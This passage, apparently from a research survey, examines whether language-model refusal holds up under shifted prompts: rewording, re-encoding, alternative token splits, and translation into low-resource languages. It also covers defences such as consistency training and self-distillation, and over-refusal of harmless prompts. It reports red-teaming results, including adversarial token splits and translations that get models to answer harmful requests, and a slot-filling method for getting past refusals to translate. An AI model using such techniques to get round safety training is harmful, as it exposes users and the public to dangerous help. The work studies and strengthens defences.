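The guarantee is weaker than it looks because it covers only the long-run average rate of violations. Violations could cluster right after a shift, and the software could offset them later by setting limits higher than necessary. In principle, it could even meet a 10% target by setting an infinitely high limit for 90% of prompts and an impossibly low one for the rest, though such limits would give no information about any particular prompt.

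Opoku and Banahene tried to improve behaviour on individual prompts by giving more weight to past prompts that resembled the current one. They proved that, at a fixed level, the extra chance of a violation is at most twice the weighted average distance between the risk distributions of past prompts and that of the current prompt. Nobody can calculate this distance without knowing how risky the current prompt is, so the result is not a usable certificate. In their experiments, weighting by similarity had no consistent advantage over simpler methods that used only recent prompts.

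Adjustment also can't make up for a model that is too inaccurate on the new prompts. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates how often a system has to abstain. Let μ be the model's error rate if it answered everything, and suppose it answers a share p of prompts with an error rate of at most α. Even if it would have been wrong on every prompt it skipped, μ can be at most αp + (1 − p). Rearranging gives

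share of prompts skipped ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

A model that is wrong on 24% of prompts has to skip at least 15.6% of them to keep the error rate among its answers at or below 10%, whatever threshold or uncertainty score is used.

Kotte tested 16 cases in which a system calibrated on one dataset had to work on another. The models' error rates on the new datasets were between 40% and 84%, so to meet the 10% error target they needed to skip at least a third of the prompts and sometimes more than four fifths. A fixed threshold missed the target in 14 of the 16 cases, and so did an adaptive threshold at each of the seven step sizes tried. The adaptive threshold worked much better when the change was gradual. In tests that kept the data in time order, it reduced the number of misses from 15 out of 25 to 1.

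A more cautious monitor met the target in all 16 cases. It abstained whenever it lacked enough evidence that the error rate was below the target, and it received a grade for every prompt, including the ones it skipped. Kotte proves that grades for the answered prompts alone are not enough to guarantee the target under an arbitrary shift. With only those grades, a system has no evidence about a new kind of prompt until it starts answering such prompts, and by then its error rate may already be above the target.

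For harmful requests, someone would therefore have to quickly grade both the answers the system gave and those it withheld. Developers often get feedback on only some answers, such as those users complain about. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) presents a method for estimating performance when the population changes and outcomes are missing for some cases. In experiments based on intensive-care records, the method was more accurate than those that address only one of these problems. The paper suggests extending the method to language models.

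### Starting again with new labels

The simplest and most reliable remedy is to test the model on new prompts drawn from Q. If the developer draws 3,000 of them and the model gives no harmful answers, its failure rate on Q is at most about 0.1%. Reweighting the old test gave a limit of 5% for the chemical questions.

Far fewer labels may be enough if the target is less strict. Salem and colleagues moved Llama-3.1-8B from a broad academic benchmark to the science questions, again with a 10% limit on errors. With 25 labelled questions from the new benchmark, the system couldn't answer anything, because even if all 25 answers are correct, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the error rate is 11.3%. With 50 it answered 27.7% of questions, and with 500 it answered 70.4%, about the same as with no shift. Adding the old labels to the 500 new ones reduced this to 41.7%, because the old benchmark was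 harder and its examples made the threshold stricter than necessary.

New labels also simplify the generalization bounds for tuned models. Besides their main bound, Zhu and colleagues prove a second theorem for a different source Q. If the developer chose the model without using the new prompts, the compression penalty disappears. With m labelled prompts from Q and K answers to each,

true average score on Q ≥ measured average − (1 + 1/√K) · √( ln(2/δ) / 2m )

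For 4,096 prompts with 64 answers each, the penalty at δ = 0.05 is 2.4 percentage points, compared with a main penalty of 8.6 for the mathematics model on its own training source. The new theorem treats the new prompts as an ordinary held-out test and carries over no information from the training prompts.

Zhu and colleagues applied it to their four compressed models, testing each on the three domains it hadn't trained on. All twelve bounds were non-vacuous, and nine were above the base model's accuracy. The mathematics model did best, with a proved accuracy on general-knowledge questions 25.9 points above the base model's. The SQL model did worst, with a proved accuracy on mathematics 4.0 points below the base model's. Part of that gap comes from the penalty, and the SQL model's measured accuracy was only about 1.6 points below the base model's, so the bound doesn't prove that the SQL training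 did much harm.

A "non-vacuous" bound is also a weak guarantee here, because it only means that the proved accuracy was above zero. No model trained on another domain had a bound as high as 13% on SQL. But the results do establish that training can improve answers to quite different prompts, and that the direction matters, since training on mathematics gave a proved improvement on SQL but not the reverse.

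The theorem also requires a grader that works on the new prompts. Zhu and colleagues could meet this requirement easily because a program can check the answers in all of their domains. It is harder to meet for refusals, since a grader trained on plain-English examples may make more mistakes when the form of the prompts and answers changes.

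## Does refusal survive rewording and re-encoding?

Rewording a harmful request usually produces a prompt that had no chance of being sampled in training or testing, so the only way to find out whether a model still refuses is to try it. Such tests are easy to run, but the results are harder to interpret because a new wording can change what the person is asking for, whether the model understands it, and how accurately a grader judges the answer.

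### The same requests in other styles

In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) built a test that later studies have reused. They collected 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories, worded them all as instructions, and made 20 altered versions of each. They ran 56 models on the original requests and eight of those models on the altered versions. A response counted as a refusal unless it gave substantial help. A small language model fine-tuned on human labels graded the responses. Its agreement with people was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

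The table gives the effect of four writing styles on the refusal rate, in percentage points. The models date from 2023 and 2024.

| Model | Original refusal rate | Question | Slang | Misspellings | Technical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70% | −2 | −12 | −5 | −19 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 84% | +1 | −3 | 0 | −15 |
| Llama-3-8B | 78% | −2 | −5 | −8 | −10 |
| Llama-3-70B | 65% | +1 | −9 | −1 | −10 |
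| Gemma-7B | 82% | +1 | +4 | −12 | −17 |
| Vicuna-7B | 65% | +8 | +4 | +2 | −13 |
| Mistral-7B | 33% | +13 | +11 | −2 | −16 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 32% | +11 | 0 | −1 | −8 |

Turning instructions into questions changed refusal by at most two points in five models and raised it by 8 to 13 points in the other three. Of these four styles, only technical terms lowered refusal in every model. Versions designed to persuade the model usually lowered refusal much more.

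Xie and colleagues also encoded the requests in four ways, but the resulting refusal rates are misleading. Mistral's refusal rate rose from 33% to almost 100%, mostly because it couldn't read the text and replied with nonsense, which counts as a refusal. GPT-4o refused less often than usual in two of the four, possibly because it could read more of them. So a high refusal rate on encoded prompts may disappear when a developer moves to a more capable model.

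In *PsychoSafe*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) ran the test on a much newer model, Qwen3.5-27B. It refused 82.9% of the original requests and an average of 74.6% across 19 altered versions, with a low of 41%. The average includes the four encodings, which the model often failed to decode. Without them, the average was about 70%.

They then fine-tuned the model on 7,019 prompts paired with supportive refusals, covering five areas such as self-harm and weapons. Across three system-prompt settings and all 19 altered versions, the grader marked only 9 of 22,971 answers as compliance, and the researchers found that none of the nine gave real help. But the model refused other unsafe requests less often after fine-tuning. Its refusal rate fell from 59% to 17% on 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, which pairs harmless prompts with unsafe ones in similar wording.

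Barmina and colleagues suggest that the model treated the XSTest prompts as outside the five areas it had trained on. Topic alone can't explain the difference, because SORRY-Bench also covers many topics outside those areas. Some of the difference may come from grading. SORRY-Bench counts any answer without substantial help as a refusal, while XSTest grading requires the answer to decline, so a vague supportive reply could count as a refusal on SORRY-Bench but not on XSTest.

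Refusal also depends on the grammatical form of a request (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024, *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*; Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026, *Mood Matters*). Klerings and colleagues traced this partly to training data dominated by instructions. Training on more varied sentences cut compliance with harmful requests in the worst-case grammatical form from 85% to 8%.

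### Stable averages, unstable requests

An average refusal rate can stay almost the same across wordings while the model's response to individual requests changes a great deal. Let f(g, r) be the failure rate when request r appears in form g. A tester can find the form with the highest average failure rate, or can take the worst form for each request separately and then average. The second number is never smaller:

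the largest over g of [ the average over r of f(g, r) ] ≤ the average over r of [ the largest over g of f(g, r) ]

The two sides are equal only if a single form is the worst one for every request.

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) wrote 370 harmful requests in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect phrasing. They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all at temperature 0.

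The average refusal rate across the five models was between 75% and 82% for every form of the prompt. Only 6 of 20 comparisons with the original wording showed a statistically significant change in harmful answers, and most of those changes were reductions. These averages could lead a developer to conclude that wording hardly matters.

The results for individual requests were less reassuring. For each model, between 5% and 13% of requests got a safe answer in the original wording but a harmful one in at least one other form. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gap. It gave harmful answers to 14.9% of requests in the original wording, which was its worst single form, and to 27.8% in at least one form, a difference of 48 requests.

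Repeating a prompt five times could also turn up extra failures by chance, so Zhou and colleagues gave two of the models the original wording five times. The text of the answers often changed, but no request switched from safe to harmful. Changing the form exposed new failures on 6.2% and 9.2% of requests in the same two models, so chance probably doesn't explain those failures. They didn't run this check on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Other models need the check too, because *The Instability of Safety* found some flips even at temperature 0.

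The same requests tended to fail in different forms. If the five results for each request had been independent, between 26% and 58% of requests would have failed at least once, but the observed range was 12% to 28%. Because of this correlation, rewordings count for less than independent prompts in a held-out test. The five forms are not a random sample of possible wordings, and three of the four new ones relied on the same Chinese translation software, so more varied wordings might well expose more failures.

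The refusal rate and the rate of harmful answers can also fall together. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 71.4% of requests in English and 58.6% in Chinese, yet its share of harmful answers was 14.9% in English and 7.8% in Chinese. Many of its Chinese answers neither refused nor gave useful help.

### Refusing harmless prompts

Zhou and colleagues also made the same changes of form to 250 harmless prompts. Each model refused the changed versions of between 6% and 18% of the prompts it had answered in their original wording. In these models, rewording therefore led to refusals of some harmless requests, as well as preventing refusals of some harmful ones.

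Models with similar overall refusal rates can also differ in how consistently they refuse similar prompts. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) tested models on about 10,000 harmless prompts, made by rewording 2,000 originals. For each refused prompt, they found the five most similar prompts that the model had answered and scored how differently the model had processed these from the refused one. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but 40.9% of Mistral's refusals scored above the threshold for a serious inconsistency, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. The score is indirect, because it compares how the model processes two prompts and doesn't establish that they mean the same thing.

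Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined where such refusals come from in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. Harmful training prompts contain many harmless phrases, such as "Can you help me" or "create a video", and training a model to refuse the whole prompt can also teach it to refuse other prompts containing those phrases. The paper calls these phrases *refusal triggers*.

Researchers removed only the harm from each harmful training prompt. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. They then reworded the harmless version three times, moving further from the original each time, and measured how often the fine-tuned models refused.

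| Harmless prompt | Llama 3 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful training prompt with the harm removed | 71.4% | 66.9% |
| Slightly reworded | 70.6% | 66.1% |
| Moderately reworded | 64.3% | 62.3% |
| Heavily reworded | 45.4% | 31.7% |

Before this training, the Llama 3 model, a version with its safety training removed, refused under 4% of these prompts. The two models were trained with different methods, so the columns aren't a comparison of the models. The decline with distance matches the linear example of fine-tuning, in which transfer depends on how closely two prompts' features align. But the experiment doesn't completely isolate distance, because the heavily reworded prompts also left out details such as the filing cabinet and may have sounded more innocent.

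The remedy for over-refusal also worked better when the harmless training prompts were close to the refusal triggers. When Xue and colleagues trained the Llama 3 model to refuse harmful prompts and to answer about 22,000 general instructions, it refused 96% of school mathematics problems. Replacing the general instructions with 248 harmless prompts made from the refusal triggers cut this to 1%, but raised compliance with harmful requests on SORRY-Bench from 1.4% to 8.0%. These figures come from searching answers for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can miss refusals worded differently.

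### One text, many splits

All of these studies changed the text, so the request may have changed too. Tokenization allows a cleaner test because the same text can be split in different ways. Before a language model processes text, software called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The word "river" might be one token, but the vocabulary may also contain "riv" and "er", as well as the individual letters.

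A five-letter word has four gaps between letters, and each gap can be cut or left alone, so there are up to 2⁴ = 16 ways to split the word into tokens. A 50-character request has up to 2⁴⁹, or about 560 trillion. The real number is smaller because the vocabulary doesn't contain every piece, but it still grows exponentially with length. The tokenizer always picks the same split, called the canonical one, and ordinary training uses only that split.

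Each way of splitting a text into tokens is a different prompt, even though a person would see identical text. Ordinary training and use involve only the canonical split. To send any other, someone has to submit token numbers directly, which is possible with open-weight models and with online services that accept token numbers.

In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) first tested how one extra cut in a sentence's tokenization affects how well the OLMo-2-7B base model predicts the text that follows. They tried 526 cuts across twenty sentences. A typical cut made the following text about 10% less probable, but 39% of cuts made it more probable. Cutting "river" in one sentence made it about 56 times less probable. Adding more cuts worsened prediction in every sentence, but at very different rates, so results for one text are a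 poor guide to another.

The instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2-7B gave no unsafe answers to 200 harmful requests in their canonical split into tokens. With random splits that added many tokens, 22.8% of attempts produced an unsafe answer. When a program searched for a damaging split of each request, the figure was 40.0%.

### What ordinary training leaves open

Wolf and colleagues prove that training on other splits of the prompt need not conflict with ordinary training. Let Z be the text of a prompt, X the text that should follow it, and s a split of Z. If the choice of s depends only on Z, then s carries no extra information about X. The average training loss is then the sum of three parts:

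- the entropy of X given Z, which measures how unpredictable the right continuation is and doesn't depend on the model
- the average KL divergence from the true distribution of X to the model's distribution given s
- a penalty for spreading the probability of X over unusual splits of the answer

The last two parts are never negative, and both are zero for a model that gives the right distribution for every split and writes its answers canonically. The lowest possible loss is therefore the entropy, as in ordinary training.

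For example, suppose the right behaviour on a prompt is to refuse with probability 0.9, and that refusal and compliance are the only two answers. A model that refuses with probability 0.9 on the canonical split has a loss of 0.325, which is the entropy of the right behaviour. If the same model refuses with probability 0.6 on another split, its loss there is 0.551. Training on the second split can remove the extra 0.226, which ordinary training never measures. RLHF similarly leaves the model's behaviour on a cipher prompt unconstrained when the developer trains only on the plain-English version.

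Re-splitting the answers is different because it changes what the model is trained to output. If each answer could appear in either of two splits with equal probability, the lowest possible loss would rise by ln 2, or 0.693, and the best model would copy the random splits. Wolf and colleagues saw this in one model that they trained on re-split answers, where 92% of output tokens departed from the canonical split.

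The proof is about the best possible model. It doesn't show that a real model with limited capacity can learn to handle other splits without losing something else.

### Consistency training

Wolf and colleagues' remedy is *consistency training*, which fine-tunes a model to behave on other splits of a text as it already behaves on the canonical one. A frozen copy of the original model receives the canonical split, the model in training receives other splits, and the loss penalizes differences between the two models. The output-based version compares their next-token probabilities at each position in an answer that the frozen copy generated. Another version compares their internal activations at the end of the prompt. Neither version needs prompts to be labeled as harmful or harmless.

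The original model refuses prompts in the canonical split but might not refuse those in other splits. Consistency training copies its behaviour on the canonical split to those other splits, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF compares two models on the same prompt.

Wolf and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B on a mixture of harmless instructions and 320 harmful requests, using eight random splits of each sampled prompt. They then tested it on the 200 other harmful requests and ran a new search for damaging splits against each trained model.

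| Training | Unsafe answers under adversarial splits |
|---|---|
| None | 40.0% |
| Canonical splits only | 32.5% |
| Other splits, harmless prompts only (output-based) | 31.5% |
| Other splits, harmless and harmful prompts (output-based) | 2.0% |
| Other splits, harmless and harmful prompts (activation-based) | 3.8% |

Training on harmless prompts alone did little for refusal, even though it removed about three quarters of the distance between the final-layer activations for re-split harmful requests and those for the canonical versions. The model had learned to process unusual splits much more like ordinary text, but whatever refusal depends on apparently lay mostly in the remaining quarter. Adding harmful prompts to the training removed almost all of the distance and most of the failures. Closer internal representations therefore don't prove that refusal will transfer.

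The splits used in training also had to be severe enough. After output-based training with splits that lengthened prompts by an average of 28%, the model still gave unsafe answers 16.5% of the time. The main experiments used splits that made prompts 3.6 times as long. Training on mild alterations gives only partial protection against stronger ones, even when the text never changes.

### More splits or more prompts?

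Each prompt has trillions of splits, so Wolf and colleagues tested whether training on more splits per prompt can make up for having fewer prompts. Using output-based training on Llama-3.2-3B, they cut the number of distinct prompts to a half, a quarter and an eighth. In one set of runs they kept eight splits per prompt, and in another they raised the number to 16, 32 and 64 to compensate. Without any consistency training, 39.4% of the model's answers under adversarial splits were unsafe.

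| Distinct prompts | Unsafe answers, 8 splits per prompt | Unsafe answers, more splits per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.2% | – |
| A half | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| A quarter | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| An eighth | 6.0% | 20.6% |

Extra splits never made up for the missing prompts. With an eighth of the prompts, they made the results much worse and also increased the loss of accuracy on school mathematics from 15.9 points to 25.9. Extra answers per prompt have a similar limit in RLHF.

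The objective mattered, however. When Wolf and colleagues matched internal activations along the answer as well as at the end of the prompt, the rate of unsafe answers stayed between 1.3% and 2.6% no matter how few prompts they used. They did only one training run per setting, on one small model, so it is too early to say how general either pattern is.

### Costs and transfer to other changes

Output-based consistency training also reduced unsafe answers under adversarial splits in the two other model families, from 32.0% to 0.5% on Llama-3.2-3B and from 38.5% to 9.5% on gemma-3-4b. But every model lost accuracy on ordinary tasks. The table gives the change in percentage points on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and instruction following (IFEval).

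| Model | Version | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Output-based | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Activation-based | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Output-based | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Activation-based | −29.3 | −2.4 | −18.9 |
| gemma-3-4b | Output-based | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |
| gemma-3-4b | Activation-based | −9.5 | −54.1 | −44.0 |

Some of these losses would make a model unusable, even though the proof allows for a model that loses nothing. Llama-3.2-3B also refused more harmless XSTest prompts after output-based training, 19% instead of 6%. The rate for OLMo-2-7B barely changed.

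Protection against unusual splits carried over to some other changes. Random spelling errors raised OLMo-2-7B's rate of unsafe answers from zero to 19.5%. Both versions of consistency training kept the rate at or below 1%, although neither had included spelling errors. The model trained only on harmless prompts had a rate of 26.5%, higher than that of the untrained model.

The improvements did not always carry over to an automated attack that adds text to the prompt. Activation-based training lowered the attack's success on all three models, while output-based training lowered it on Llama-3.2-3B and raised it on the other two. Both methods produced large improvements on unusual splits, so a developer who tested only those would have missed this difference.

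The absolute rates of unsafe answers in these experiments are probably too high. A person checked 56 answers that the automatic grader had marked unsafe and agreed on only 39, though those answers came from an earlier round of testing. A second grader gave lower rates throughout but, like the first, marked fewer answers unsafe after training than before.

### When is it the same request?

A model refuses "the same request" in another form only if both forms ask for the same help. Re-splitting guarantees this because the text is identical, but reworded prompts need to be checked. Zhou and colleagues had a language model rate whether each rewording kept the original intent. When they removed those that didn't, the share of requests for which Gemini 2.5 Pro answered at least one form harmfully fell only slightly, from 27.8% to 25.9%. They point out that earlier studies of altered prompts often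 didn't check whether the intent had changed.

Other checks were looser. Klerings and colleagues inspected samples of each grammatical form. Anonto and colleagues required a similarity score of at least 0.60 between numerical summaries of the two sentences. A score above that threshold can confirm that the sentences share a topic, but it is weak evidence that they share an intent. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and a request to open one legally have similar wording, but a model should treat them differently.

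The standard for a harmful answer also has to stay fixed, and the grader has to apply it equally well to every form. Zhou and colleagues compared their grader's verdicts on harmful answers with a person's. Agreement was 0.92 for English, 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for mixed text, where 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that grading errors didn't produce their main result, although only one person labelled the answers.

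A tester may mistake confusion for refusal if the model doesn't understand the new form of a request, as with the encoded requests in SORRY-Bench. Giving the model harmless requests in the same encoding would help to tell the two apart. The tester also needs to keep the temperature and system prompt the same, and to run the original wording several times to see how much the answers vary by chance.

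With these controls, a developer can measure invariance for a stated list of forms, but would still have to assume it for any other form. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the five models gave no harmful answer in any of the five forms for 72% to 88% of requests, depending on the model.

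## Does refusal survive translation into other languages?

Translating a request changes nearly all of its tokens, many more than most rewordings do, but not the help requested. Whether the model still refuses depends on what it has learned about the new language. Models learn most of their languages in pretraining, the training on a large body of text that comes before fine-tuning, and some languages are rare in that text. Those languages are usually even rarer in safety training, which developers do mostly in English.

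Researchers call languages with little available text low-resource, but they disagree about which languages qualify. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, put every language except English in their weaker group, including Chinese and Italian. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) counts only Yoruba as truly low-resource among the 14 languages in an earlier refusal benchmark.

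In *LSR* (2026), a test in four West African languages, refusal rates fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55%. The English result did not indicate this drop, because a test's limit on the failure rate does not cover languages that had no chance of appearing in the test.

### Three explanations for a lower refusal rate

The safety training may not have transferred, in which case the model understands a harmful request and helps with it, although it would have refused in English. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) looked for this by measuring refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately. In lower-resource languages, models often answered harmful requests as well as harmless ones, even though their internal activations still distinguished the two.

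The model may also not understand the language well enough. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen-3-8B read a Swahili request about selling a daughter for sex as a question about wedding money, and replied by repeating the same few words. SORRY-Bench counts such nonsense as a refusal, while Qin and colleagues count it as a failure, so the same answer raises the refusal rate in one study and lowers it in the other.

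The third possibility is that the measurement is wrong. A bad translation can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, which makes a good answer look like a failure. Automatic graders also get worse outside the major languages. Miao and colleagues compared the verdicts of GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3, a model built to judge safety, and found that they agreed on 97% of English answers, 74% of Korean ones and 65% of Swahili ones. When two graders disagree about whether an answer is safe, one of them is wrong, so their error rates in Swahili must add up to at least 35%. The worse grader therefore misjudges at least 17.5% of Swahili answers, which is more than many of the differences that studies report between models.

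In *AfriGuard* (2026), the measured refusal rates depended on the grader. One grader gave low refusal rates for unsafe prompts in most of the ten African languages tested. A second, developed for the study, gave higher rates, possibly in part because it could process long inputs that the first cut short.

Checks by native speakers help validate graders, and *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) used one for its Somali grader. Qin and colleagues had people check 1,956 answers and found over 97% agreement with GPT-4o. But the checkers read English machine translations, so they could have missed translation errors.

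### Sixty languages from one set of templates

Collecting harmful requests in many languages is difficult because well-trained models often refuse to translate them. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) avoided these refusals by having a model replace the few words that make a request harmful with a labelled slot, such as "illicit substance". The model translates the remaining template, which is harmless, and then fills the slot directly in the target language. The researchers also filled the same slots with something innocent to get harmless prompts with nearly identical wording, which they used to measure over-refusal.

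They turned 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, into 216,486 prompts in 60 languages. They also expanded 2,500 requests from a second collection, WildGuardMix, into 44 languages. For testing, they held back 500 of these requests and every version made from them, so no test prompt was a rewording of a training prompt.

Safety experts fluent in 11 of the languages gave the prompts an average naturalness rating of 4.43 out of 5. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so the over-refusal figures are probably too high.

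The table gives the percentage of HarmBench prompts that each model answered harmfully, and the percentage of harmless prompts it refused.

| Model | Original English | Translated | With local details | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 25.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
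| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.6 |

A developer who tested only in English would have ranked Olmo among the safest of these models and Llama as the most dangerous, but on translated prompts Olmo was the most dangerous and Llama was in the middle. The effect of translation also depended on the source of the requests. It lowered Gemma's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench but raised it from 0.8% to 3.2% on WildGuardMix, whose requests are mostly written as attacks.

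The difference between the first two columns may not be due to language alone. The original requests are unchanged, while the translated ones also have new words in their template slots, and the choice of words matters a great deal. Neuwinger and colleagues found that trying only one filling per template would have missed about half of the templates that produced a harmful answer with at least one filling.

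A model can refuse almost all harmful prompts in 60 languages without refusing many harmless ones, as Qwen3.5-27B did on HarmBench. On WildGuardMix, however, it refused 17% of harmless prompts, and GPT-OSS-20B refused even more. GPT-OSS-20B's low rate of harmful answers is also somewhat uncertain because the grader belongs to the same family of models.

### What local details add

A translated request usually keeps the cultural references of the English original. To change this, Neuwinger and colleagues had a model write a "cultural card" for nearly every language, listing local groups, organisations, historical events and sensitive subjects. They inserted items from the cards into about 27% of the templates, those with slots where local references made sense.

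In a paired comparison, the local versions lowered the rate of harmful answers for five of seven models on HarmBench and six of seven on WildGuardMix, but raised it for Apertus-8B.

When the researchers kept the rest of the wording fixed, local and generic details caused harmful answers about equally often, but often on different requests. Of the requests that failed in either version, only 40–45% failed in both, and roughly a quarter failed only with local details. A test that only translated the requests, without adding local details, would have missed that quarter.

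Neuwinger and colleagues also trained models on their corpus. The share of harmful answers to the multilingual HarmBench prompts fell from 15.9% to 2.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 21.5% to 2.9% for Olmo-3-7B. It fell nearly as much in languages missing from the training data as in those included, which is good evidence of transfer. But the training also lowered Llama's score on school mathematics from 84.0% to 68.5% and raised Olmo's rate of refusing harmless prompts from 2.7% to 19.8%.

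### Why tuning appeared to fail in Swahili

Qin and colleagues trained models on data in four languages (English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali) and tested them in ten. Their standard method was supervised fine-tuning on safe answers that GPT-4o wrote in each training language.

Their own method, self-distillation, needs no written answers. A frozen copy of the model receives a harmful request in Bengali, for example, along with its English version and an instruction to reason in English but answer in Bengali. The model in training receives only the Bengali request. The loss is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, with extra weight on tokens where the frozen copy's prediction is confident and the trained model's prediction differs. This resembles consistency training across token splits, except that the frozen copy also receives a translation.

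The table shows the percentage of Qwen-3-8B's answers that were unsafe or unusable on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests with translations checked by native speakers. In the version of self-distillation shown, the frozen copy generated the answers used for training.

| Language | In training data | Before tuning | Standard tuning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 13.7 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
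| Chinese | Yes | 6.3 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Arabic | Yes | 12.7 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Bengali | Yes | 22.2 | 8.9 | 4.8 |
| Italian | No | 14.0 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| Vietnamese | No | 10.5 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| Korean | No | 13.3 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Thai | No | 9.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Javanese | No | 19.7 | 35.9 | 17.5 |
| Swahili | No | 94.9 | 96.2 | 63.8 |

Standard tuning helped in eight languages, made Javanese much worse and left Swahili at about 95%. Their absence from the training data can't fully explain this, because Italian, Vietnamese, Korean and Thai were also absent and still improved.

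The Swahili failure rates also count unusable answers as well as unsafe ones, so the 95% figure doesn't mean that 95% of the answers were harmful. After self-distillation, 57.1% of the Swahili answers were unusable and 6.7% were unsafe. Under SORRY-Bench's rule, the failure rate would have been 6.7% instead of 63.8%. Qin and colleagues don't give this breakdown for the other two columns, so their results don't show how many harmful answers the untuned model gave in Swahili or whether standard tuning changed that number.

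The results for LLaMA-3-8B are clearer because few of its failures were unusable text. Its failure rate in Swahili was 69.5% before tuning, 50.8% after standard tuning and 6.0% after self-distillation. The model could evidently refuse in Swahili without any Swahili training data, but standard tuning on ordinary examples of refusals in four other languages still left it failing about half the time. Standard tuning also cut its score on a multilingual knowledge test from 48.2% to 17.7%, while self-distillation cut it only to 46.6%.

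The improvement doesn't seem to depend on the grader. On a second set of requests, Qwen's average failure rate fell from 22.1% before tuning to 6.5% after self-distillation according to one grader, from 17.2% to 4.8% according to another, and from 19.6% to 3.9% according to a third. But self-distillation can only teach the model what the frozen copy already does, and Qwen's frozen copy failed on an average of 5.7% of MultiJail prompts even with the English version to help it.

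### English data alone

Safety data are easiest to get in English, so a developer would like to know how well English data alone teach a model to refuse harmful requests in other languages. Miao and colleagues tuned models on English requests and refusals alone, and then on the same data plus translations. In both cases they adjusted less than 1% of the weights, chosen for their apparent role in refusal. The table gives the average percentage of harmful answers across languages on MultiJail and on AdvBench-x, another translated set of harmful requests.

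| Model and test | Before tuning | English only | English and translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, AdvBench-x | 3.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MultiJail | 12.3 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 22.8 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 15.2 | 23.4 | 8.3 |

Tuning on English data alone achieved most of the improvement for Gemma, but on MultiJail it helped Qwen little or made it worse. It is unclear which, because the study's tables give different rates for Qwen before tuning, one of them 28.1%. Whichever starting rate is correct, adding translations cut Qwen's rate by about two thirds compared with English data alone.

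A calculation by Miao and colleagues helps to explain the difference. Let g_E and g_S be the gradients of the training loss on English and Swahili requests, which are the directions in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change. If the Swahili data have weight α in training, one small step with learning rate η changes the Swahili loss by approximately

−η · (g_E · g_S + α · |g_S|²)

With English data alone, α is zero and only the first term remains. As in the linear example of fine-tuning, this term can lower the loss, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on how closely the two gradients align. That alignment depends on how the model represents the two languages. Swahili data add the second term, which always lowers the loss unless the Swahili gradient is zero.

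Training data in other languages can partly make up for missing data in the target language. Miao and colleagues tuned Gemma five times, each time leaving out Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian or Nepali and testing on the omitted language. The average rate of harmful answers on MultiJail in the omitted language still fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. Neuwinger and colleagues report in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) that English-only training also transferred unevenly.

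Miao and colleagues checked for over-refusal with XSTest, which is in English. Refusals of harmless prompts fell slightly for Gemma and Llama but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen. Their multilingual check used ordinary knowledge questions, which the tuned models refused at most 0.56% of the time. Neither test includes harmless Swahili requests that sound dangerous, where over-refusal would be most likely.

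### Commercial models

The evidence on commercial models is hard to compare with these results. Anthropic reported a 5.33% failure rate for Claude Fable 5.1, but that is an average over seven languages. If each language had an equal share of the prompts, the model could fail 37% of the time in one language and never in the other six. Separate rates for each language would show whether failures are concentrated in this way.

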